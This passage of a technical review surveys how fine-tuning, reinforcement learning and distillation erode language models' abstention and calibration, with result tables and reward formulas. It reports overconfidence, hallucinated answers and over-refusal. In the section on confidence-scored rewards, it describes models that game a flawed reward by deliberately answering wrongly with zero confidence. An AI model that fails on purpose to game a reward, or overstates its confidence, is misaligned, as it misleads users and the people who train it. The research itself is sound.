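| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA | 0 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| R-Tuning | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 19 | 7 |
| Experience replay | 81 | 49 | 65 | 64 | 73 | 78 |
| SEAT | 95 | 98 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Experience replay mixes other data into the training. EWC and CLoRA, two other methods that aim to prevent forgetting, never scored above 27%. Shen and colleagues checked beforehand that both untuned models could abstain, but they don't report their scores, so the exact size of the fall is unknown.

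The test questions are unanswerable because they concern fictitious things, so the fall in abstention cannot be due to a change in what the models know. The models became either less inclined to abstain or more confident in invented answers. These scores alone do not show whether the tuned models still distinguished internally between questions they could and could not answer.

R-Tuning's low scores are surprising for a method that teaches abstention. The R-Tuning models reproduced the new facts almost perfectly, so their training data must have included the answers. The variant that replaces answers with refusals could not have taught them these facts, because it would have trained them to refuse the same questions.

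Shen and colleagues' own method, also called SEAT, changes training in two ways. First, it freezes a random 80% of the weights, which limits how far the model can move. Second, it adds a penalty based on altered names. For each training example, the researchers replace the subject with an invented name and compare the next-word probabilities of the original and tuned models. The total loss is

L = L(new facts) + γ × KL(original model ‖ tuned model, on altered names),

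where KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model would not claim to know anything about the invented person, the tuned model pays for making up an answer. The method needs no examples of refusals.

Both parts of SEAT matter. For Llama on PISTOL, full fine-tuning scored 0%, the penalty alone 63%, freezing alone 81% and the two together 95%. The SEAT models also recalled ordinary facts correctly about 99% of the time, so they were not simply refusing everything. Models tuned on PISTOL and tested on TOFU, or the reverse, still abstained on 91–96% of the questions.

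These experiments are close to a worst case. The researchers trained the models until their recall of the new facts reached at least 0.97 out of 1. Under ordinary fine-tuning, every example also showed the model answering a question it did not know the answer to. A developer who tunes more briefly, or on more varied data, may see a smaller loss.

### Learning new facts and forgetting old ones

The length of training mattered a great deal in a related experiment. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. They first sorted the facts by asking the model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt. They called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and highly known if its most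 likely answer was right with every prompt. They then varied the share of unknown facts in a training set of fixed size.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the training data was half known and half unknown facts, test accuracy peaked at 43.0% after a few passes through the data, by which point the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all and test accuracy had dropped to 38.8%, so stopping early avoided most of the harm.

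Training only on unknown facts did more damage. Accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy barely changed for a model trained only on highly known facts, going from 98.7% to 98.4%.

If a model forgot this much, an abstention policy it had learned earlier would fail to refuse many questions the model could no longer answer. Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions at the early stopping point and got 61.8% of those right. After 50 passes over the training data, it answered 55.6% and still got 61.8% of those right.

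After long training, the model answered about 21% of all test questions wrongly, compared with 61% when it learned the unknown facts instead. Correct answers fell from about 36% to 34%. The extra refusals removed right and wrong answers in roughly the same proportion as before, which suggests a slow drift towards over-refusal. The drift is much smaller than the fall in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

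*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same forgetting in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When it trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Penalizing the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier, lightly tuned copy reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

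More realistic data did less harm. After tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the untuned model.

Gekhman and colleagues found that the damage spread to types of question absent from the training data, and they suggest that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues, who interpret the damage differently, tested this idea by teaching the model which countries invented places belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If training on unknown facts teaches a habit of guessing, both kinds of name should do similar harm. After a million new facts, however, the realistic names had cut accuracy on known facts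 by 39 points and the random identifiers by no more than 4.

Partly random names had effects in between. With 10,000 new facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for random identifiers, then by 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names became more realistic. Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which learning a fact about one subject changes the scores of answers about another in proportion to

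(size of the update) × (overlap between the two subjects' internal representations).

Fine-tuning makes a model forget an old fact when it makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one. The model should therefore first forget facts whose right answer was only slightly more probable than the next-best answer, especially if their subjects resemble those in the new training data. This suggests that if the abstention policy isn't updated, its new failures to abstain will cluster among questions the model could barely answer before fine-tuning and questions about the topics of the new data.

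This is good evidence that interference between similar names causes most of the forgetting. It does not rule out a separate habit of guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues tested questions the model had known, while Shen and colleagues tested questions no model could answer. Training on random identifiers might leave known facts intact and still weaken abstention. Both remedies keep the tuned model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy. Shen and colleagues do this on altered names, and Kaplan and colleagues on the training examples themselves.

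### When coverage falls faster than accuracy

Fine-tuning also shifts the scores that threshold systems rely on. Shihab and colleagues fitted a cut-off to give 90% set coverage, then kept using it while they fine-tuned the model on one task after another. They used five models: Pythia 410M and 1.4B, Llama-3 1B and 8B, and Mistral 7B. Each went through eight sequences of tasks:

- GLUE, a group of short language-understanding tasks
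- SuperGLUE, a harder group of the same kind
- general questions, then legal ones
- general questions, then medical ones
- general questions, then programming problems
- MMLU questions in order of difficulty
- news articles on changing topics
- a mixture of the legal, difficulty and news sequences

The researchers leave the programming sequence out of their main averages because programming has no fixed list of candidate answers. Across the other seven sequences, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by about 5.5. They report that coverage loss was 3.4 times accuracy loss on average. The ratio depends on how it is averaged. Dividing the two averages gives about 3.7, and taking the mean of the 35 individual ratios, calculated from rounded figures, gives about 4.1.

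Llama-3 8B had the largest gap. On the GLUE sequence, its coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61, while its accuracy fell by only 3 points. The correct option was thus missing from the candidate set on 39% of questions, up from 8%. If one of these sets held a single option, a system that answers when only one candidate remains would have answered wrongly. Over the seven sequences, the model lost 15–33 points of coverage and 3–8 points of accuracy.

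Methods that protect accuracy protected coverage much less. The researchers tested ten of them on Llama-3 8B with the mixed sequence. Plain fine-tuning lost 8.3 points of accuracy and 33.1 of coverage. The best method, experience replay with 5% of the old data, reduced the accuracy loss to 1.7 points but the coverage loss only to 22.8. A developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that replay had almost solved the problem. Refitting the cut-off on the current model recovers most of the lost coverage.

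Stable accuracy means little, however, if a model was guessing to begin with. Before tuning, Pythia-1.4B scored 30% on MNLI, a three-option task on which random guessing would score about 33%. It scored 39% on QNLI and 49% on RTE, which have two options each. After the model trained on SST-2, an unrelated film-review sentiment task, its MNLI coverage fell from 0.87 to 0.34 while its accuracy moved by only 2 points. The fall in coverage is real, but MNLI accuracy was already no better than chance, so this example cannot show that uncertainty estimates fail before knowledge does. The same objection applies to any task on which a larger model started near chance.

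Coverage sometimes rose instead. By the end of the GLUE sequence, Pythia-1.4B's coverage at the old threshold had reached 1.00 on both MNLI and MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing). Coverage above the target usually means larger sets and more abstention, so the same old threshold can cause under-refusal at one stage of training and over-refusal at another.

### Familiar data, new knowledge and overconfidence

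The findings on forgetting suggest keeping unfamiliar facts out of the training data. But Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* that familiar data makes models overconfident. They sorted questions into known and unknown using Gekhman and colleagues' method, then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on six mixtures of the same size, ranging from all unknown to all known. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, calibration worsened as the share of known questions grew. The same trend appeared on questions from other datasets and in Llama-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models.

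When the model trained on known questions, its confidence kept rising after its accuracy stopped improving at about 200 steps, whereas accuracy and confidence rose together when it trained on unknown questions. Training on known questions also led to worse ranking, which moving the threshold would not fix. After 600 steps, AUROC was 0.77 with known questions and 0.85 with unknown ones.

Standard fine-tuning on complete datasets also produced overconfident models, even on test questions like those in the training data. The last column shows the effect of CogCalib, a method that Wang and colleagues propose.

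| Dataset | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with CogCalib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 580 | 78.0% | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 81.4% | 0.165 | 0.048 |
| Winogrande, medium | 2,258 | 84.5% | 0.148 | 0.041 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8% | 0.112 | 0.025 |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1% | 0.095 | 0.020 |

If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence was at least 96% on all five datasets. Memorisation may explain why this seems to contradict the prediction that supervised fine-tuning preserves calibration on familiar kinds of question. The prediction assumes the model has learned the overall pattern of the data, but a model that goes through a small training set several times can memorise it. Near-certainty is then justified on the training questions but not on new ones. ECE falls as the datasets get larger, which fits this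 explanation, although the larger datasets also had higher accuracy, which left less room for overconfidence.

CogCalib checks during training whether the model already gives the correct answer a high probability. If so, it adds a penalty for overconfidence. Otherwise, it trains in the ordinary way. In the version shown, the penalty is label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for the other options. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on all five datasets. Removing questions the model already knew was less reliable. Cutting a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

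Wang and colleagues concluded that new knowledge improves calibration, and Gekhman and colleagues concluded that it increases hallucination. Both conclusions can hold because Gekhman and colleagues counted lost correct answers, while Wang and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time with a mean confidence of 95%, and another is right 70% of the time with a mean confidence of 72%. The second model makes more errors, but it is overconfident by 2 points instead of 15.

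The training also differed. Gekhman and colleagues' largest losses came after 50 passes through isolated facts, where learning one fact does little to help with another. Most of Wang and colleagues' questions were multiple-choice, and practice on a science question that the model gets wrong may help it with others. Accuracy in their experiments did not change consistently with the share of unknown questions. They found the same calibration trend on an open-ended set of medical questions, so the multiple-choice format cannot fully explain that trend.

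Gekhman and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results don't show whether a confidence threshold set before fine-tuning would still work afterward. The model's confidence in its answers may have fallen as its accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. If it did, the old threshold would catch many of the new errors. If confidence stayed high, learning new facts would cause more overconfidence as well as more errors, and the threshold would let those errors through.

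## Experiments on reinforcement learning and reasoning training

Reinforcement learning can damage both forms of abstention policy. After training that rewards only correct answers, models refuse fewer unanswerable questions, and their confidence stays close to certainty even when they are wrong. The damage depends heavily on the reward, and other stages of training sometimes cause more.

### Preference training and calibration

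OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provided early evidence by comparing GPT-4 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This stage included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people are likely to prefer. On a subset of MMLU, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's answer probabilities rose from 0.007 to 0.074, so an abstention threshold fitted to the pretrained model would have needed refitting.

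The comparison has only two measurements, so it can't show which part of post-training harmed calibration. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined the stages separately in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, using LLaMA-7B. They measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next word of ordinary text, predicting the names of things in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions. They concluded that instruction tuning, supervised fine-tuning on example requests and responses, caused the harm. RLHF then left calibration roughly unchanged.

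Calibration was worse after training on instruction data written by another model than after training on data written by people. Training only a small number of added weights limited the harm. Accuracy stayed mostly stable, so the change was mainly in confidence.

The two results are compatible. If instruction tuning harms calibration and the harm persists through RLHF, a comparison of the first and last versions will show a decline like GPT-4's. But LLaMA-7B is a single small model from 2023, and Zhu and colleagues studied rewards for responses people prefer. Their result is weak evidence about RLVR, which rewards only correct answers and which developers now use to train models to reason step by step.

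### The hallucination tax

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested how RLVR affects refusals. The study trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, all of them answerable, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned nothing.

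After training, the models almost never refused unanswerable questions. One of these questions came from a problem in which the task is to find the number erased from a set of consecutive positive integers starting with 1, given that the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The researchers deleted the words "starting with 1", so the problem no longer had a unique solution. The trained model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

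Shi and colleagues report that refusal rates fell by more than 80% in some cases, but even before training, each model refused no more than about 20% of the unanswerable questions on average. On UMWP, a set of maths word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. The scoring counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box, so a model that pointed out the missing information in other words got no credit.

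Although the incentive to guess applies directly only to answerable questions, the habit of answering spread to unanswerable ones in this experiment.

To restore the refusals, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite problems to make them unanswerable. It could delete a key fact, make one vague (changing "20 white pebbles" to "more than 20"), add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that 87% of the rewrites in it had worked. The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with rewritten ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point.

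Each cell in the table gives the percentage after ordinary training, followed by the percentage after training on this mixture.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable questions refused** | | | | |
| Rewritten problems | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 75 | 0 → 1 |
| UMWP | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 79 | 0 → 4 |
| SelfAware (general questions) | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 1 → 70 | 16 → 35 |
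| **Answerable problems solved** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 83 → 79 | 80 → 80 |
| MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 43 → 40 | 70 → 70 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 11 → 9 | 23 → 22 |
| Minerva | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 19 | 17 → 17 |
| AMC23 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 15 → 12 | 57 → 47 |

Three of the models learned to refuse, but the smallest hardly did until the mixture contained 30% unanswerable problems, which raised its average refusal rate to about 90%.

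The largest loss of accuracy was 10 points, for the smallest model on AMC23. Over-refusal is an unlikely cause, since that model refused only 1% of the rewritten problems, which it should have refused. AMC23 has 40 problems, so 10 points is four problems. The accuracy is an average over eight runs, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from having so few problems.

The mixture also sets an implicit threshold for refusing. Under this reward, the expected reward for answering is the probability that the answer is correct, and the expected reward for refusing is the probability that the problem is unanswerable. If a model cannot tell sound problems from flawed ones and solves a share s of the sound ones, then with 10% unanswerable problems, it expects 0.9s for answering and 0.1 for refusing, so it should refuse if s is below about 0.11. With 50%, the expected rewards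 are 0.5s and 0.5, so it should refuse everything. Real models can partly tell the two kinds of problem apart, but the incentive to over-refuse still grows with the share of unanswerable problems.

The results mostly fit this. With a 50% mixture, average accuracy on the answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was an exception and stayed at 50–53% with every mixture.

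Shi and colleagues did not measure over-refusal on answerable factual questions. Their five answerable tests cover maths and some physics, and they used only the 1,032 unanswerable questions from SelfAware, leaving out its answerable general questions. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" to anything outside maths would score close to 100% on this subset. Shi and colleagues interpret the high scores as a sign that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge, but indiscriminate refusal of factual questions could produce the same scores.

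The reward is another reason for doubt. The training teaches models to spot flawed questions, but a model that recognizes a sound problem as too hard for it earns nothing for saying "I don't know", so a guess is at least as good.

### Separating the stages of training

*AbstentionBench* covers a wider range of models and questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. These questions omit necessary information, assume something false, depend on opinion, concern something nobody knows, or ask about events after the model's training data ended. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains, including by asking for clarification or correcting a false premise. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample.

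The benchmark's best-known result is that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% on average, which is a difference in percentage points averaged over two pairs of models. Recall was 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and 0.46 for the DeepSeek R1 model built from it. It was 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.43 for s1.1, a version fine-tuned to reason. As a share of the original recall, the drops are 30% and 39%. Accuracy rose by 3 points in the first pair and 5 in the second.

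Neither pair isolates reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek made its model by distilling the larger R1 into Llama, and s1.1 is a fine-tuned model. The Tülu 3 models, which all start from Llama 3.1, are more useful because the Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and RLVR on maths and on instructions that a program can check.

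| Stage | 8B recall | 8B accuracy | 70B recall | 70B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| RLVR | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Preference tuning raised recall by 10 points in both models, and RLVR then lowered it by only 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger. On average, the full sequence of training therefore made the models abstain more often when they should.

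The 8B model's recall dropped sharply on questions whose context left out necessary information, which the average doesn't show. This drop happened during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. The Tülu training data also included examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources, which may have inflated the scores of the trained versions.

The same results also suggest that the choice of post-training recipe matters more than the RLVR stage. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which starts from the same pretrained model as Tülu 3 8B, reached a recall of 0.66, compared with 0.51 for the finished Tülu model, but its accuracy was 5 points lower.

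The contrast with the hallucination tax probably has several causes. Shi and colleagues trained only on maths and recognized only one form of refusal. The Tülu models had already been through preference tuning that increased abstention, and the *AbstentionBench* judge accepted many forms of refusal. We shouldn't expect every round of RLVR to eliminate refusals.

Longer reasoning can also reduce abstention without any change to the weights. When s1.1 could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, it solved more problems but abstained on fewer of the unanswerable ones in UMWP. On a version of GSM8K with missing information, its abstention did not improve. OpenAI's o1 showed no consistent effect. On science questions from GPQA, its recall was 0.63 with low reasoning effort, 0.78 with medium and 0.60 with high. Models may therefore abstain less after reasoning training partly because they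 reason for longer.

The reasoning models' written reasoning often included doubts, but the models then gave a definite answer. Counting these doubts as abstentions raised recall but lowered precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate), because the reasoning also included doubts about questions the models should have answered.

### Matched instruct and reasoning models

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared the instruct and reasoning versions of six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3, OLMo, Falcon and Phi models. The questions came from *AbstentionBench* and QuestBench, where the unanswerable items are school maths problems with one quantity removed. In the prompt, the researchers warned the models that information might be missing and told them to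 stop and abstain if it was.

Even with this warning, every reasoning model did worse at abstaining than at answering. The instruct models as a group did better at abstaining, largely because of four of the six pairs. The gap between answering and abstaining was therefore larger in the reasoning versions, which the researchers attribute to reasoning training. But better answers can also widen the gap, so its size does not measure how much abstention was lost. The two versions of a released model may also differ in more than one stage of training.

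On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models usually first mentioned missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues used this to design a reward for stopping sooner, which increased abstention.

Most of the tests in these studies use unanswerable questions, so a fall in refusals shows that the models became less inclined to abstain and can't be explained by their having learned more answers. The models probably did learn to answer more questions, since reinforcement learning made many of them more accurate, but none of the three studies checked whether they kept refusing the questions they had newly learned to answer. The *AbstentionBench* questions about recent events don't test this either, because the models don't know the answers before or after training.

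### Why rewarding correctness leaves models overconfident

RLVR also affects policies that use a confidence threshold. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the maths dataset that Shi and colleagues used. The model's average confidence, calculated from its word probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A threshold of 0.95 that excluded many answers before training would exclude very few after it.

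The usual calibration measure missed this. Averaged over five maths tests, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, which looks like an improvement. The researchers therefore also measured calibration error only in the groups where confidence exceeded accuracy, and this rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (By the formula they give, the second measure can never exceed ECE. The reported values do exceed it, so they must have calculated it differently, and its direction is more informative than its size.)

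The confidence scores also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.75 for confidence based on word probabilities, and from 0.61 to 0.53 for confidence that the model stated in words, which left the stated confidence almost useless for this purpose. A new threshold could therefore repair only part of the damage to the probability-based scores.

A correctness reward does not depend on the model's confidence, and the model produces almost no moderately confident responses for reinforcement learning to strengthen. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models before any further training. In 94.6–99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, the final choice had a probability above 0.99.

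A second experiment shows where this certainty comes from. The researchers replaced the model's written reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different choice. The model switched to the new choice in 92–100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The reasoning settles the choice before the model writes it, so the probability of the final word mostly reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a choice and is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning is sound.

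The same study compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, using 500 training examples. The table gives accuracy and ECE on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The last column shows a modified form of GRPO.

| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | GRPO with calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5%, 0.299 | 68.6%, 0.074 | 73.7%, 0.244 | 73.7%, 0.160 |
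| Qwen3-4B | 77.0%, 0.210 | 79.1%, 0.088 | 81.8%, 0.170 | 79.2%, 0.129 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 | 82.4%, 0.106 |

GRPO lowered ECE in all three models, mostly because accuracy moved closer to mean confidence, which was 97–98% before GRPO and 98–99% after it. In these models, RLVR preserved existing overconfidence more than it added to it.

Supervised fine-tuning appears to give much better calibration than GRPO, including on a second multiple-choice set that wasn't in the training data. But the GRPO models reason before they choose, while the supervised models were trained to choose directly. Written reasoning makes the final choice look certain, so some of the improvement may come from removing it. The result doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning would calibrate a model that still reasons before choosing.

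### Rewards that score confidence

The studies below make calibration part of reinforcement learning. None of them then trains the calibrated model further with an ordinary correctness reward, so they don't establish how well the calibration would survive that training.

The modified GRPO in the last column of the table adds a loss that acts directly on the final choice. If the answer is right, the loss trains the model to give that choice a high probability. If the answer is wrong, it pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality. This reduced ECE by 4 to 8 points compared with ordinary GRPO. Accuracy did not fall for the smallest model, but it fell by 2.7 points for the middle one and 1.4 points for the largest.

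Other methods ask the model to state a confidence c and include it in the reward. A common choice is the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between c and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). If k is the weight of the penalty, a correct answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc². For a model whose chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p − k[p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²].

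For any positive k, this is highest when c = p, so the reward favours honest confidence. Substituting c = p gives

p − kp(1 − p).

With k = 1 this equals p², which increases as the model becomes more likely to be right. With k = 2 it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative if p is below one half. A model can avoid the loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. If the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.09 points with k = 1 but −0.12 with k = 2.

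*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards have this flaw and tests whether models exploit it. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B Instruct after training. The first three columns are for HotpotQA questions with two source passages removed, and the last three are for DeepMath, a set of maths problems. The logarithmic reward is 1 + ln c for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The hybrid resembles the Brier reward at low confidence and the logarithmic one at high confidence.

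| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier–logarithmic hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 22.6% | 29.2% |

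With k = 2, the model lost a larger share of its correct answers on harder questions, as expected from the formula. The logarithmic reward did more damage, which is also consistent with the formula, because a certain failure earns more expected reward than a real attempt whenever the chance of answering correctly, p, is below about 0.65. Some models ended up replying "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

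This behaviour is partly reasonable as an abstention policy. If an error loses 1 point, the best policy is to give up when p is below one half, so k = 2 amounts to an unstated abstention threshold of 0.5. The collapse on DeepMath goes much further, since the model gave up on problems it had a good chance of solving, possibly because its confidence didn't distinguish them from the rest. If the model states the same confidence every time and its average chance of success is below one half, failing on everything gets a higher reward than trying.

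Models don't always exploit the flaw in the reward. On BigMath, another set of maths problems, training with k = 2 left accuracy on the hard questions almost unchanged, at 31.9% compared with 32.3% for the correctness reward. The hybrid reward gives models no incentive to fail on purpose, but it still lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 13 to 20 points.

Rewards without the flaw differ in which errors they tolerate. Tan and colleagues constructed a series of such rewards, with increasingly heavy penalties for overconfidence. Heavier penalties generally led to lower stated confidence in the three models they tested, and the correctness reward tended to produce the most overconfidence. A developer who wants a cautious model could therefore choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more heavily.

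Ma and colleagues found a clearer loss of accuracy when they tested RLCR, an earlier method that combines a correctness reward with the Brier score. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with GRPO. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so this is a difference of about two problems. Across all five maths tests, average accuracy was 0.9 points lower with RLCR, and ECE fell from 0.372 to 0.139. On one version of the LiveCodeBench programming test, RLCR solved 26.7% of the problems and GRPO solved 32.0%.

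Their own method, DCPO, gives the answer and the stated confidence separate rewards. The reward for correctness updates only the words of the reasoning and answer, and the reward for confidence updates only the words that state it. The target for confidence combines the result of the individual answer with the share of correct answers in its group:

target = λ × (group's share correct) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this answer is correct, otherwise 0).

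If two of eight sampled answers are correct and λ is 0.5, the target confidence is 0.625 for each correct answer and 0.125 for each wrong one. The closer the stated confidence is to the target, the higher the reward. Using the group's share of correct answers makes the target less noisy, and using each answer's own result teaches the model to distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy on the maths tests with an ECE of 0.128, while a GRPO model that also had to state its confidence averaged 57.4% with an ECE of 0.372. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation and let both rewards update the whole response, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This supports their explanation that the two goals interfere with each other during training. On the three programming tests, DCPO matched GRPO's average accuracy of about 51% and reduced ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

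## Experiments on distillation

A student model that copies its teacher's answers and refusals also copies the teacher's knowledge boundary, which may not match its own. Few experiments test this directly. In the available tests, students lose a small share of their refusals and take on some of their teachers' overconfidence. A student can also refuse far too often if its training data contain refusals that don't reflect what it knows.

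### A boundary that belongs to another model

In a hypothetical example, a teacher model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and refuses the rest. A smaller student knows 500 answers, 450 of which the teacher also knows. If the student copies the teacher's decisions about when to answer but doesn't gain its knowledge, it will answer 250 questions incorrectly and refuse 50 it could have answered. With 1 point per correct answer, a 3-point penalty per error and no points for refusals, it scores 450 − 750 = −300. If it answered only the questions it knows, it would score 500.

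A real student learns some of the teacher's answers, at least to the training questions. But every example where the teacher answers a question the student can't answer also trains the student to answer while uncertain. In experiments on new facts, Shen and colleagues showed that this kind of training can eliminate abstention.

Researchers therefore usually take refusal labels from the model they are going to train. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, using the share of correct answers among 30 of the model's own attempts. Cheng, Sun and colleagues explained in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) that they wanted the model to use its internal knowledge instead of learning to recognise certain patterns of question. *Towards Reliable Large Audio Language Model* (2025) applies the same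 rule to audio models.

Cheng and colleagues also tested this directly by fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-chat on TriviaQA questions with refusal labels from three models: Llama itself, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. They counted a question as known only if the model that supplied the labels answered it correctly ten times out of ten. By this standard, 45.05% of the test questions counted as known for Llama, and *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* gives the same figure for Llama's accuracy before tuning.

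The table shows what the tuned model did, as a percentage of all test questions. It judges refusals by what Llama knew before tuning.

| Source of labels | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Appropriate refusals | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama itself | 28.6 | 6.0 | 46.2 | 19.2 |
| Mistral | 18.4 | 3.3 | 50.7 | 27.7 |
| Baichuan | 8.9 | 1.7 | 53.1 | 36.4 |

With Baichuan's labels, Llama refused about four fifths of the questions it had known how to answer, compared with about two fifths with its own labels. The share of questions that it either answered correctly or appropriately refused fell from 74.8% to 69.0% with Mistral's labels and to 61.9% with Baichuan's.

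But the other models' labels also contained many more refusals, which alone would make Llama refuse more. Compared with training on its own labels, training on Mistral's raised Llama's refusal rate by about 13 points, and 35% of the extra refusals were appropriate. Baichuan's labels raised it by 24 points, and 29% of the extra refusals were appropriate. If the extra refusals had fallen at random on the questions that Llama answered after training on its own labels, about 25% would have been appropriate. Much of the damage therefore looks like a general increase in refusals. To isolate the effect of a mismatched boundary, a researcher would have to give each set of labels the same number of refusals.

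The penalty for errors also affects whether the other models' labels made the policy worse. Llama's own labels score higher than Mistral's if the penalty is below about 3.8 points, and higher than Baichuan's if it is below about 4.6. Above those penalties, the other models' labels score higher because the errors avoided through extra caution outweigh the lost answers.

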